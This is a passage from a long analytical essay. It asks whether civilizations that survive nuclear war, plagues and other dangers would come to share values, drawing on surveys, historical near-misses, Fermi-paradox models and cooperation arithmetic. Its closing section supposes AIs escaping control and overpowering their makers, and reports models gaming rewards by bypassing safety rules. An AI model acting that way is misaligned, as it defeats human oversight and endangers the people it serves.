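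An earlier experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, published in 2013, similarly found that support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when people learned that it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the number of American lives at stake in the Iranian war. The percentages below come from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, and each is based on the preferences of roughly 200 people.

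| American deaths expected from a ground war | Prefer a nuclear strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a nuclear strike killing two million |
|---|---|---|
| Number not given | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

About a fifth of respondents would kill 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers, and about as many would kill two million, so the number of victims hardly affected their answers. Half still preferred a ground war in which 40,000 Americans would die. For some of them the objection may be as firm as Tannenwald supposes, but a large part of the public would drop it to save enough American soldiers.

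As far as these results can be compared with the earlier study's, they don't show the taboo weakening, a possibility that NTI's *Risky Business* raises. With 20,000 American lives at stake, 46% preferred the smaller nuclear strike, whereas in Sagan and Valentino's experiment more respondents had preferred that strike to the invasion. The samples and wording differ, so this isn't good evidence that the taboo is getting stronger either.

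Support for using the bomb varied widely with people's general attitudes. Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on how many harsh domestic policies they supported. Across the versions with the smaller strike, about 10% of the least punitive group preferred to use the bomb, compared with 47% of the most punitive. So the kind of person who holds office during a war could matter a great deal.

These surveys have weaknesses as tests of a taboo. Respondents risked nothing, and Iran could not strike back with nuclear weapons. The Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) describes an experiment by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells in which support fell when people read vivid accounts of a nuclear attack's effects, and when they learned that the enemy might retaliate. A president would have both kinds of information. People also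 sound stricter when they state a principle in advance than when they make a choice in a hypothetical scenario. In a 2025 survey by UMass Amherst, 62% of Americans with military training supported nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans.

### The Baruch Plan and the president's authority

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, would create an authority to own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would have inspectors in every country, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

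The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and would not give up the veto. Each government had good reason to distrust the order the other proposed. Under the Soviet order, the Americans would have disarmed with no assurance that Soviet scientists had stopped work, while the American order required the Soviets to admit inspectors and abandon their own project while their rival still had the only arsenal. The plan passed in the UN's Atomic Energy Commission by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it could not proceed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

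This case is discouraging for anyone who expects danger to unite the world, because it failed to do so even though conditions favored cooperation. Only one state had the bomb, everyone had just seen what it could do, and a world war had just ended. If Wendt is right that states need a century or two to trust a common authority, they would have to survive that period with the weapons under national control.

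Control is far more concentrated inside the nuclear states. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Others check that the order is genuine and carry it out, but none of them can legally veto it. The usual justification is speed, since a missile can cross the world in about half an hour and the president might have only minutes to respond to a warning.

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that letting a president launch nuclear weapons alone is incompatible with democracy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and older kinds of war also needed many soldiers, who could refuse to fight. A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people without persuading anyone. If she is right, a dangerous technology has centralized power through its speed alone, without any civilization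 having to die, and the result may be more dangerous than what it replaced.

In the 1950s, many officers could have fired the nuclear weapons in their charge. The locks and codes that the United States introduced in the 1960s greatly reduced the number of people able to start a war on their own. Central control still depends on the judgement of the person at the top. Requiring a second official to agree would make a mistaken attack less likely, though the same faulty warning might mislead both of them.

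In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal authority to do this. In the UMass Amherst survey, 44% of those with military training wanted the law to require approval from someone besides the president.

### Four explanations for 81 years without use

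Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly, and why India and Pakistan kept their 1999 war small. It explains less about wars in which only one side had the bomb. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without either using nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, so all three apparently expected an opponent with the bomb not to use it.

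Norms fit those cases better. But most of those cases also fit the view that nuclear weapons are poor tools for the wars countries actually fight, and the two explanations are hard to separate when a government had both reasons. John Mueller goes further and argues that the great powers would have avoided another world war even without the bomb, because the last one had been so terrible.

Few actors have ever been in a position to use nuclear bombs because the bombs are hard to make. If a battery and some glass had been enough, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, deterrence and norms among nine governments would hardly have mattered. A civilization on another planet would face the same physics, so this difficulty would protect reckless civilizations as much as careful ones and would not select for particular values.

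The remaining explanation is luck, which may have prevented nuclear war on several known occasions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was stifling. By one crew member's account, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and helped to calm him. Surviving accounts disagree about the details, including how close Savitsky came to firing.

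On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile attack, because an exercise scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off and bomber crews went on alert. Officers ended the alert after an independent check with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no missiles. Seven months later a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms.

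On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the warning. Even if he had passed it on as genuine, Soviet leaders might have waited for confirmation from ground radar.

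Scott Sagan examined the American cases in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and reached pessimistic conclusions. Safeguards interact in ways their designers don't foresee, so adding more can create new ways to fail. The exercise scenario that caused the 1979 false alarm, for example, was meant to make crews more reliable. Organizations also learn badly from near-accidents because the people involved have reasons to hide them. Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials have become overconfident about their ability to manage nuclear crises because they treat a good outcome as proof that someone was in control. Some of the good outcomes depended on chance or on someone departing from procedure.

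The same incidents can also be read as evidence of sturdiness, because something stopped the escalation each time. The odds of surviving them all depend on how close each one came to war. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Pelopidas and three colleagues, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use. The chance of getting through all 13 was 88% if each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, but 25% if each had a 10% chance. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the archives of most nuclear states remain closed.

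### What survival proves

If the risk of nuclear war has been the same every year since 1945, a risk of 0.1% a year gives a 92% chance of no nuclear war over those 81 years, and a risk of 1% gives 44%. So the absence of nuclear war favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Somebody who started by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favour it by 20 to one.

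The record is strong evidence against a very high annual risk. At 5% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 1.6%. But 81 years without one can barely distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from a risk of 1%, even though a civilization would probably last for centuries at the lower risk and probably wouldn't at the higher. Even if the risk has been low, the calculation doesn't show whether Tannenwald's taboo or the price of enriched uranium kept it low.

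Some writers think that survival tells us even less than this. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can only ever find themselves in a history compatible with their own existence. Their past will therefore contain fewer catastrophes than they should expect in general. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some period and Q the chance that observers still exist after one. Among the histories that end with observers, the share containing a catastrophe is:

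PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it if it does. Only about 9% of the histories that still contain observers would then include the catastrophe. Observers who estimated the risk from how often catastrophes appear in such histories would underestimate it more than fivefold. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of the past in which a disaster could have happened but would have left nobody to find traces of it.

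The argument applies poorly to nuclear war because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to remember them. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, but that would still leave a few billion survivors. If Q is 90% instead of 10%, the share in the example is 47%, close to the true 50%. Our history books would probably record such a war if it had happened, and they contain none.

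In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument even for catastrophes that would kill everyone. He denies that our inability to observe such an event biases estimates based on the historical record. Russian roulette helps show why this is plausible. Suppose a gun is equally likely to be empty or to have a bullet in one of its six chambers, and the player spins the cylinder before each shot. Someone who is still alive after ten shots should be about 86% confident that the gun is empty. Although she could never have observed her own death, her survival is evidence of an empty gun because she was more likely to survive with one.

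Defenders of the anthropic shadow may reply that an observer should take her existence as given, since she could not ask the question otherwise. If they were right, surviving a danger that leaves no observers would be no evidence about how large the danger was. In the nuclear calculation, the dispute is over whether the evidence favours the safer hypothesis by two to one, not at all, or somewhere in between. Most nuclear wars would leave observers, so the ratio is close to two to one on either view. The short record is a much bigger problem for the calculation than the shadow is.

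### Whether values changed

Americans approve of the atomic bombings of Japan less than they did in 1945. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, records a fall in approval from 85% in August 1945 to 46% in 2015. In a Pew survey for the 80th anniversary, which used a different question, 35% called the bombings justified, according to Mahoning Matters. Preble reports that in late 1945 almost 23% wished their country had quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender, but by 2015 fewer than 3% did.

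This is a real change in what people approve of, and it happened within a lifetime. But people give up nothing by disapproving of an old war. Sagan and Valentino's respondents belonged to the same public, and when the enemy was a country they disliked and the soldiers at risk were alive, a large share of them made the choice that most of their compatriots had come to regret or doubt.

Governments have changed their institutions more reliably than their aims. After the Cuban crisis, they installed a direct line between Washington and Moscow, put locks on their warheads and deployed missiles in submarines that an enemy can't easily find. Each measure works even for leaders who would destroy the other side if they could do it safely. The treaties also worked without a change in aims, and several have lapsed as the governments that signed them lost interest. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute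 that publishes Kristensen and Korda's figures, concludes that states are relying on nuclear weapons more, after decades of trying to reduce their role.

Most states also support a moral movement against nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) finds that a growing majority reject the weapons as a threat to everyone's security, while 42 countries are giving them a larger role in their defence. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning them. The states that object most strongly mostly have the least to give up, so their votes are limited evidence of what they would do if they had an arsenal and a dangerous neighbour.

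The best test of conscience would be a time when one country could use the bomb without fear of a nuclear reply. The United States was in that position from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which is some evidence of conscience. But in 1948 it had only about 50 bombs, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe if war came, so fear could still have stopped it. If somebody learned to track every missile submarine, a government with thousands of warheads might face the same choice again with much less to fear.

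## Whether survivors would share values or only behaviour

Historians can find out what Eisenhower and Dulles said privately about nuclear weapons. Nobody has such records for another planet, so people who write about extraterrestrial civilizations have had to guess the character of those civilizations from only the assumption that they survived.

In *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin reports the best-known guess, Sagan's view that species which reached the nuclear age without curing themselves of aggression would wipe themselves out. Sagan and the astronomer William Newman also gave reasons why the survivors might be hard to find, two of which Brin describes in *Xenology*, an essay from the 1980s. Truly advanced cultures would keep their populations constant and so feel less pressure to settle other worlds, and people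 who could live forever might become so afraid of accidents that they stopped expanding. Peaceful, contented and terrified species would therefore all stay at home, even if their values differed.

People also guess at the motives of civilizations from which we have heard nothing. Alexander Zaitsev, who has used planetary radar to send messages to the stars, calls quiet civilizations cowards who need coaxing. Brin replies that they may know of a danger that humans don't. He also recalls that Soviet doctrine expected any advanced civilization to be altruistic and socialist.

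Brin doubts that older species are necessarily wiser or more restrained, because colonists who look after their new worlds can't make others who travel far away do the same, and the selfish ones are likely to spread faster. He also notes that most human societies with farming and metal tools became hierarchies in which a few families ruled and tried to stay in power. He argues that if this pattern is common elsewhere, many species may be stuck under rulers who forbid spaceflight because it might upset the social order. Such rulers might also forbid the research that leads to existentially hazardous technology, which could help their civilizations last. These old civilizations would resemble one another, but not in the way Sagan hoped.

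### What an empty sky can prove

Self-destruction would have to be almost universal to explain why we see no other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence would be almost as puzzling if 99 out of every 100 civilizations had destroyed themselves. If the galaxy had produced a million civilizations, 10,000 would still be left, and if even one of them expanded, it would be visible.

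"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that the absence of visible civilizations needs no special explanation. Suppose the chance that a civilization arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But using the full range of each factor gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

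That example is artificial, but Sandberg and colleagues got a similar result by recombining estimates from the scientific literature, which gave roughly a one in three chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. The silence is therefore poor evidence that most civilizations destroy themselves, and it can't show that a harsh filter has made the survivors alike. The case for shared values has to rest on what is known about how civilizations fail and what happens to those that survive.

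### Civilizations that stop growing

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that civilizations that grow exponentially either slow down or collapse, so the galaxy could contain slow-growing civilizations, or the remains of fast-growing ones, that no one on Earth has noticed. They mention Easter Island as a society that probably exhausted its resources, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an intelligent people who did not expand exponentially.

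Arithmetic supports part of this. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power. If that rose by 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years and the output of 100 billion such stars about 2,500 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilization could reach new stars fast enough to sustain that growth.

Every very old civilization must therefore have stopped growing at anything like that rate, whatever it values. An observer who found one with a stable economy would learn nothing about its character from this alone. Character could affect whether a civilization slowed down in time or only after a disaster. But Haqq-Misra and Baum note that a slow-growing civilization could still settle other stars, and one that had collapsed might persist in smaller numbers.

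Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, put more weight on choice. They start from research on cities, where wages, patents, crime and energy use all tend to grow faster than population. With a typical exponent of 1.2, doubling the population multiplies them by about 2.3. Growth of this kind would demand infinite resources within a finite time, so the city needs a major innovation to avoid a crisis, and then another. If N is the population when a new cycle begins and β is the exponent, the time until the next crisis is proportional to:

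1 ÷ N^(β − 1)

At an exponent of 1.2, a population ten times as large has 37% less time. Wong and Bartlett conjecture that a planet connected by the internet behaves like one enormous city. Eventually crises come faster than people can invent solutions, and the civilization burns out. It can avoid this only if it recognizes the danger early enough to work out how to put stability ahead of growth, a change they call a "homeostatic awakening". They expect civilizations to fall into two groups, one very short-lived and the other much longer-lived.

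Wong and Bartlett's examples of smaller awakenings are the protection of the ozone layer, the cuts in nuclear arsenals after the Cold War and the moratorium on whaling. "Awakening" overstates the change of heart in the first two, because the ozone treaty relied heavily on trade penalties and the nuclear powers kept enough warheads to destroy each other. Wong and Bartlett concede that a conscious awakening may not be necessary. People might become so absorbed in social media and video games that their civilization turned inward by accident. The long-lived civilizations could then include some that turned inward after reflection and others that did so through addiction.

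The theory may also be wrong about the burnout. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern among cities need not hold for a whole civilization. The pattern varies even among cities, since crime grows more slowly than population in Indian cities, with an exponent of 0.87, but faster in American ones. They also argue that Angkor and Babylon collapsed only locally, that neighbouring societies took over their people, resources and ideas, and that governments can learn from such cases. Their objection succeeds if even a few civilizations keep growing, and this would also weaken the claim about values, because those few could end up with most of the territory.

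### Whether wealth makes old societies kind

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) offers a more positive reason to expect old civilizations to be cooperative. He regards morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. Suppose a hunter has a big haul on a day when her partner finds nothing. The extra food is worth little to her, so she loses almost nothing by sharing it, and her partner survives and later feeds her. A hunter who doesn't share in that situation starves when he later finds nothing himself.

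Vallstrom expects the same logic to make societies more cooperative as they grow richer, and to leave old societies with little reason to take over whole galaxies. He thinks these societies will probably give way to superintelligent machines, which would face the same pressure.

His evidence is mixed. In experiments where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another can reject the offer, people reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger. But in some of the same studies, proposers also offered a smaller share of larger sums, and in other experiments people were more willing to lie when they stood to gain more.

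Diminishing returns don't remove the incentive to expand, either. If the benefit of resources grows logarithmically, as Vallstrom suggests it often does, each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. Going from one star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings, a far bigger difference than that between the poorest and richest people alive. A civilization would still gain from expanding, though it might decide the gain wasn't worth the trouble.

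Vallstrom also argues that nuclear war and pollution should do little to explain why we see no other civilizations, because they are problems of cooperation and evolution favours cooperation. This overlooks that the hunters came to share because those who kept their food died while others survived. But a planet that destroys itself leaves behind no neighbour that cooperates better and could take its place.

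### Why contests for power may matter more

Civilizations can fail to reach the stars in many ways besides war. They might exhaust their resources, fill their orbits with debris, or lose their scientific ability through pollution that damages brains. Their populations might shrink until research slowed, or advertising might crowd it out. Each of these dangers would favour a different trait, and some of the traits, such as a body that tolerates mercury, have nothing to do with values. If there is a general tendency, it is to remove civilizations that are slow, badly coordinated or unlucky.

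Contests within a civilization could shape its character more strongly than disasters that destroy whole civilizations. If disasters destroy nine in ten civilizations, a trait can become at most ten times as common among the survivors. But if one of 200 states comes to dominate each planet, a trait can be up to 200 times as common among the winners as among all states, even if every civilization survives. Contests among companies and individuals could add to this effect. Real contests fall well short of the limit because their outcomes depend heavily on geography and luck.

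The winners on different planets might therefore be more alike than survival alone would make them. They would probably be ambitious, good at science and able to work in large teams, since these traits help in a race for power. But teamwork aimed at beating rivals isn't the kind of cooperation that protects a civilization from its own weapons, and the desire to win could put it in more danger.

### One safe policy with many motives

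Suppose five civilizations have each banned engineered pathogens for a thousand years.

| What it wants for its own sake | Why it keeps the ban | What might end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare of everyone who can suffer | A plague would cause enormous suffering | A belief that a plague would prevent something worse |
| Obedience to a god who forbids tampering with life | The god commands it | A new revelation, or loss of faith |
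| Endless life for one ruler | The ruler might catch the disease | A vaccine that only the ruler has |
| As many mathematical proofs as possible | Dead mathematicians prove nothing | Machines that can replace mathematicians |
| The survival of one nation's descendants | The disease would spread to them | A pathogen that spares them |

As long as nothing in the last column happens, all five are equally safe from engineered plagues, so selection would leave them in the same proportions even after a thousand more years of danger.

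If these events do happen, selection can act, but it doesn't simply favour kindness. The civilization that cares about suffering could convince itself to release a plague. The religious one might keep its ban for ten thousand years without ever considering the victims, and the nationalists might use a selective pathogen successfully and survive as the only people on their planet.

Survival therefore favours whichever motives remain safe in the situations civilizations meet. Predicting which values will become common would require knowing how often each kind of temptation arises and how often giving in to it is fatal.

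### When sincere cooperation has an advantage

A sincere cooperator keeps its agreements for their own sake, and an instrumental one keeps them only while it expects to benefit. They behave alike when everyone is watching, so any difference in their survival has to come from opportunities to cheat in secret.

Suppose civilizations governed by instrumental cooperators get one such opportunity every ten years, such as a chance to secretly continue a weapons programme they had promised to close. If they always take it, and each time face a 5% chance of destroying themselves, this adds about 0.5 percentage points to their annual risk of destruction. After 500 years, sincere civilizations would have risen from 50% of the total to 92%, or to 11% if they had started at 1%. If the opportunity came only once a century, they would have risen from 50% to just 56%.

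Even this probably overstates the advantage. A far-sighted egoist would refuse a gamble with a 5% chance of killing everyone, including itself. Selection mostly removes the instrumental cooperators who are impatient or overconfident, or who keep the gains of cheating while others share the risk. It could therefore produce cautious egoists as easily as honest people.

Sincerity can also be an advantage if others can recognize it. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt can benefit the people who have them, because those people attract partners who need someone trustworthy when nobody can check what that person does.

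Suppose everyone takes a test of sincerity before entering a partnership. All sincere people pass, and so does a fraction e of the pretenders. Those who pass pair up at random. Two sincere partners gain 1 each. A sincere person who meets a pretender loses 3, and the pretender gains 2. Two pretenders gain nothing. If s is the share of sincere people in the population, they do better than pretenders when:

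s > 3e ÷ (1 + e)

If half the population is sincere, the test has to catch more than 80% of pretenders. If it catches 95%, more than 14% of the population still has to be sincere at the start, because below that level too many of those who pass are pretenders. As in the collective-risk games, cooperation can be worthwhile once it is common but still have trouble getting started.

Sincere cooperation spreads best among agents who can read one another's motives but can't monitor one another's actions. If inspectors can watch every laboratory, an instrumental cooperator has no chance to cheat and is as safe to deal with as a sincere one. If partners can see neither laboratories nor motives, they can't reward sincerity. Better surveillance would therefore make sincerity less useful, while a reliable lie detector would make it more useful.

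A civilization might also value promise-keeping for its own sake and still make promises only to its equals, much as the Turkana show restraint towards other Turkana territories but raid other ethnic groups.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom considers whether advanced civilizations could share standards of conduct across all of existence. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at that scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent machines, the operators of simulations or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

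Surviving civilizations might share preferences or only norms. Even AIs that escaped their makers' control might share preferences, since nobody knows whether such AIs tend to develop similar unintended ones. Survivors who wanted different things could still favour the same rules, just as two countries at war may both wish that a stronger power would force them to stop. Civilizations too far apart to communicate might predict one another's choices and adjust their own. One civilization might want humans to behave well only because a second civilization predicts how humans behave and lets that prediction affect something the first cares about.

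Bostrom distinguishes moral reasons to follow such norms from prudential ones. He expects superintelligent agents to follow the norms when doing so is prudent, but they may need moral motives to follow them for moral reasons. He adds that some prudential reasons may depend on ignorance. An agent that doesn't know whether it will be strong or weak has reason to support rules that protect the weak, but it loses that reason once it learns that it is strong. A civilization could therefore become less cooperative as it learned more, even if its final values stayed the same.

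Bostrom also points out that agents can have the same kind of value without wanting the same outcome. If every superintelligent machine wants high reward for itself, adding another such machine might do the others no good. The same is true of evolved creatures that each want their own children to thrive. Values like these could be identical in form throughout the galaxy and still cause wars. To agree on what should happen, civilizations would have to share aims that don't refer to themselves, such as wanting there to be less suffering anywhere.

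The idea of cosmic norms rests on five assumptions. Advanced civilizations must be rational in roughly the same sense, able to coordinate over enormous distances, and concerned about what happens far away. Some of their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and those preferences must be discoverable. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be 33%.

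Agents with different values behave less alike than one might expect. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied rational agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they tend, but only fairly weakly, to leave less to chance, keep more choices open and avoid changes in their own desires.

Coordination is even harder, because a civilization might be able to inspect its neighbour's border but not what happens thousands of light years behind it. If one civilization is much stronger than the others, they may follow its rules only because it can punish them, which is domination rather than coordination.

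One proposed list of norms that very different civilizations could share includes accurate beliefs, caution about irreversible acts, cooperation with distant peers, some moral weight for every being that can be harmed, and priority for preventing extreme suffering. Accurate beliefs are useful to almost any agent, and caution is useful to most. But an agent that doesn't already care about others has no obvious reason to give weight to a creature that can neither help nor harm it, so instrumental reasoning gives the least support to the norms that would make the universe kinder.

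### Cooperating with strangers one can never meet

Oesterheld's 2017 paper gives the most developed account of how civilizations might act alike while valuing different things. The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It builds on a puzzle about two prisoners who can each betray the other. If they are exact copies in identical cells, each can be confident that the other will choose as she does, even though neither choice causes the other. So if one stays silent, she should expect her copy to stay silent too, which leaves both better off than if both had talked.

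In a large enough universe, many agents probably reason in similar ways about whether to compromise with those who have other values. Suppose half of all civilizations want as much music as possible to exist anywhere, and half want as much forest. A civilization can pursue only its own aim and produce ten units of it, or it can pursue both aims, starting with the easiest opportunities for each, and produce seven units of each. If every civilization compromises, each pair made up of one civilization of each kind produces 14 units of music and 14 of forest, compared with ten of each if they all pursue only their own aims.

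Now suppose a music-loving civilization expects all other music-lovers to decide as it does, and expects its own decision to raise the chance that each forest-lover compromises by q. For every pair, compromising goes with a loss of three units of music from the music-lover and a gain of 7 × q from the forest-lover. It is worthwhile if:

7 × q > 3

So q must be above about 43%. The link to agents with different values has to be nearly half as strong as the link to agents with the same values, so it isn't enough for some distant strangers to think alike. Nobody has measured the strength of either link.

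Many philosophers reject the argument for cooperating with civilizations beyond the reach of light. They hold that a rational agent should consider only what its choice causes, and no choice made here can cause anything that far away. The argument also gives no reason to cooperate to a civilization that cares only about its own territory, since it gains nothing from what happens elsewhere. A civilization that accepts the argument still has to guess what the others value, which is why Oesterheld took an interest in civilizational filters. If war eliminates civilizations with certain values, agents who hope to cooperate across the universe should give those values less weight.

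Under the scheme, all participants would behave similarly, making both music and forests. But it works only if their values differ, because civilizations that already wanted the same thing would have nothing to trade. An observer who saw this behaviour on many planets and concluded that every civilization loved forests would be wrong about half of them.

### Convergence and compromise

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a similar choice for humanity's future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*. They doubt that most people with power will both discover what is good and be motivated to pursue it. They are more hopeful about a future in which only some people aim at the good but can bargain with everyone else.

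Such bargains can be very favourable when groups want different things. Suppose one group wants the solar system left as it is, and another wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The first could keep the solar system and the second could have the rest of the galaxy, giving each nearly everything it wanted. Bargaining is harder if the groups want the same stars, or if one wants to build what the other wants to prevent.

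Bargaining is also easier between agents who care little about gaining more once they have enough. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of 100. People with that preference would accept a modest share instead of fighting for everything. An agent whose satisfaction rose in direct proportion to its territory would value the certain galaxy and the gamble equally, and a slightly better chance of winning would tempt it to fight.

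Threats are a further difficulty, which Forethought treats separately from the other obstacles to trade. Someone who knows that others hate suffering could threaten to create it unless they meet certain demands. The more the victims care, the more could be extorted from them, so bargaining could leave people worse off for having good values.

Compromise requires much less agreement than convergence on shared values. Survivors can disagree about music, forests or happiness as long as they prefer the bargain to a fight. A long period of danger is therefore more likely to produce compromise than convergence, but compromise is also less stable. A side that becomes strong enough to take everything may no longer have a reason to keep the bargain, whereas one that had come to share the others' aims would have no reason to take everything.

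### Values that survival could spread

Concern for the distant future is probably the best candidate for a final value that survivors would share. A civilization that cares what happens in a thousand years has a reason to make sacrifices for safety now, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, patient planners face lower risk. But the concern could be for almost anything that takes a long time, such as a ruler's wish to live forever or mathematicians' wish to keep proving theorems without end.

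Survivors might also share a commitment to keeping promises for their own sake, where partners can read motives better than they can monitor behaviour. A slight concern for strangers might spread where safety depends on voluntary efforts by millions of people. Wanting only enough, rather than as much as possible, would make bargains easier to reach, but expansion favours the opposite, and civilizations content with enough might end up with little territory.

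These values would affect how survivors treated anyone able to harm or help them, but would do much less to protect animals, prisoners or conquered peoples. Where mistreated people might rebel or use a dangerous technology for revenge, selection for survival would give them some protection. But cruelty towards those too weak ever to threaten anyone doesn't raise the hazard rate, so a civilization could keep slaves for a million years while being patient, honest with its equals and careful with every dangerous machine.

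## Artificial intelligence as the danger to be survived

The argument for selection by survival depends on failed civilizations disappearing. Nuclear war and engineered plagues would have that effect, because they leave nobody to run the cities. But a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything, could kill or overpower its makers and keep their power stations, factories and laboratories running for its own purposes. From a distance, the planet would still seem to have an advanced civilization.

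### A failure that leaves a successor

In a hypothetical group of 100 civilizations that all build such machines, 30 keep control of them, 50 lose control and their AIs carry on without them, and 20 vanish along with their AIs. Escaped AIs then run 50 of the 80 civilizations that continue, or 62.5%, so anyone who met one of the 80 and assumed that its founders had survived would probably be wrong.

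This leak in the filter also weakens selection on the founders' character. Suppose the founders of half the 100 civilizations were careful. Of those 50 civilizations, 25 keep control, 20 lose it but continue, and five vanish. Of the 50 with careless founders, five keep control, 30 lose it but continue, and 15 vanish. Careful founders then make up 83% of those who keep control, but only 56% of the founders of all the civilizations that continue. Survival could shift the mix of founders' traits by at most 1.7 bits if only the 30 civilizations that keep control count as survivors, and by at most 0.3 bits if all 80 do. In the 20 careful civilizations that lost control, the founders' caution no longer affects decisions.

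The leak is smaller if escaped AIs tend to fail soon. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips, so an AI that killed the people who supply these before it could do their work itself would soon stop working. An AI that could do their work could probably also settle other stars, which makes runaway AI a poor explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations.

Escaped AIs in different civilizations might share the same values. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended, which can happen in endless ways. But Bostrom suggests that almost all actual failures err in the same direction, and nobody can yet rule this out. If they do so in every civilization, 62.5% of the continuing civilizations in the example would share values that none of their founders held. This convergence would result from a common error in making AIs, not from any filter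 on the founders.

There is a little evidence that AI systems share a fault. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more capable models are better at gaming these rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety rules. Perhaps any civilization that trains its machines this way gets machines that pursue reward. But the evidence comes from a few companies on one planet that use similar methods, and machines that each pursued their own reward would be rivals.

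### The race to build it first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects safety when n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

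A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance when:

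s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s, which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

Teams that know more take different risks. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
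| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
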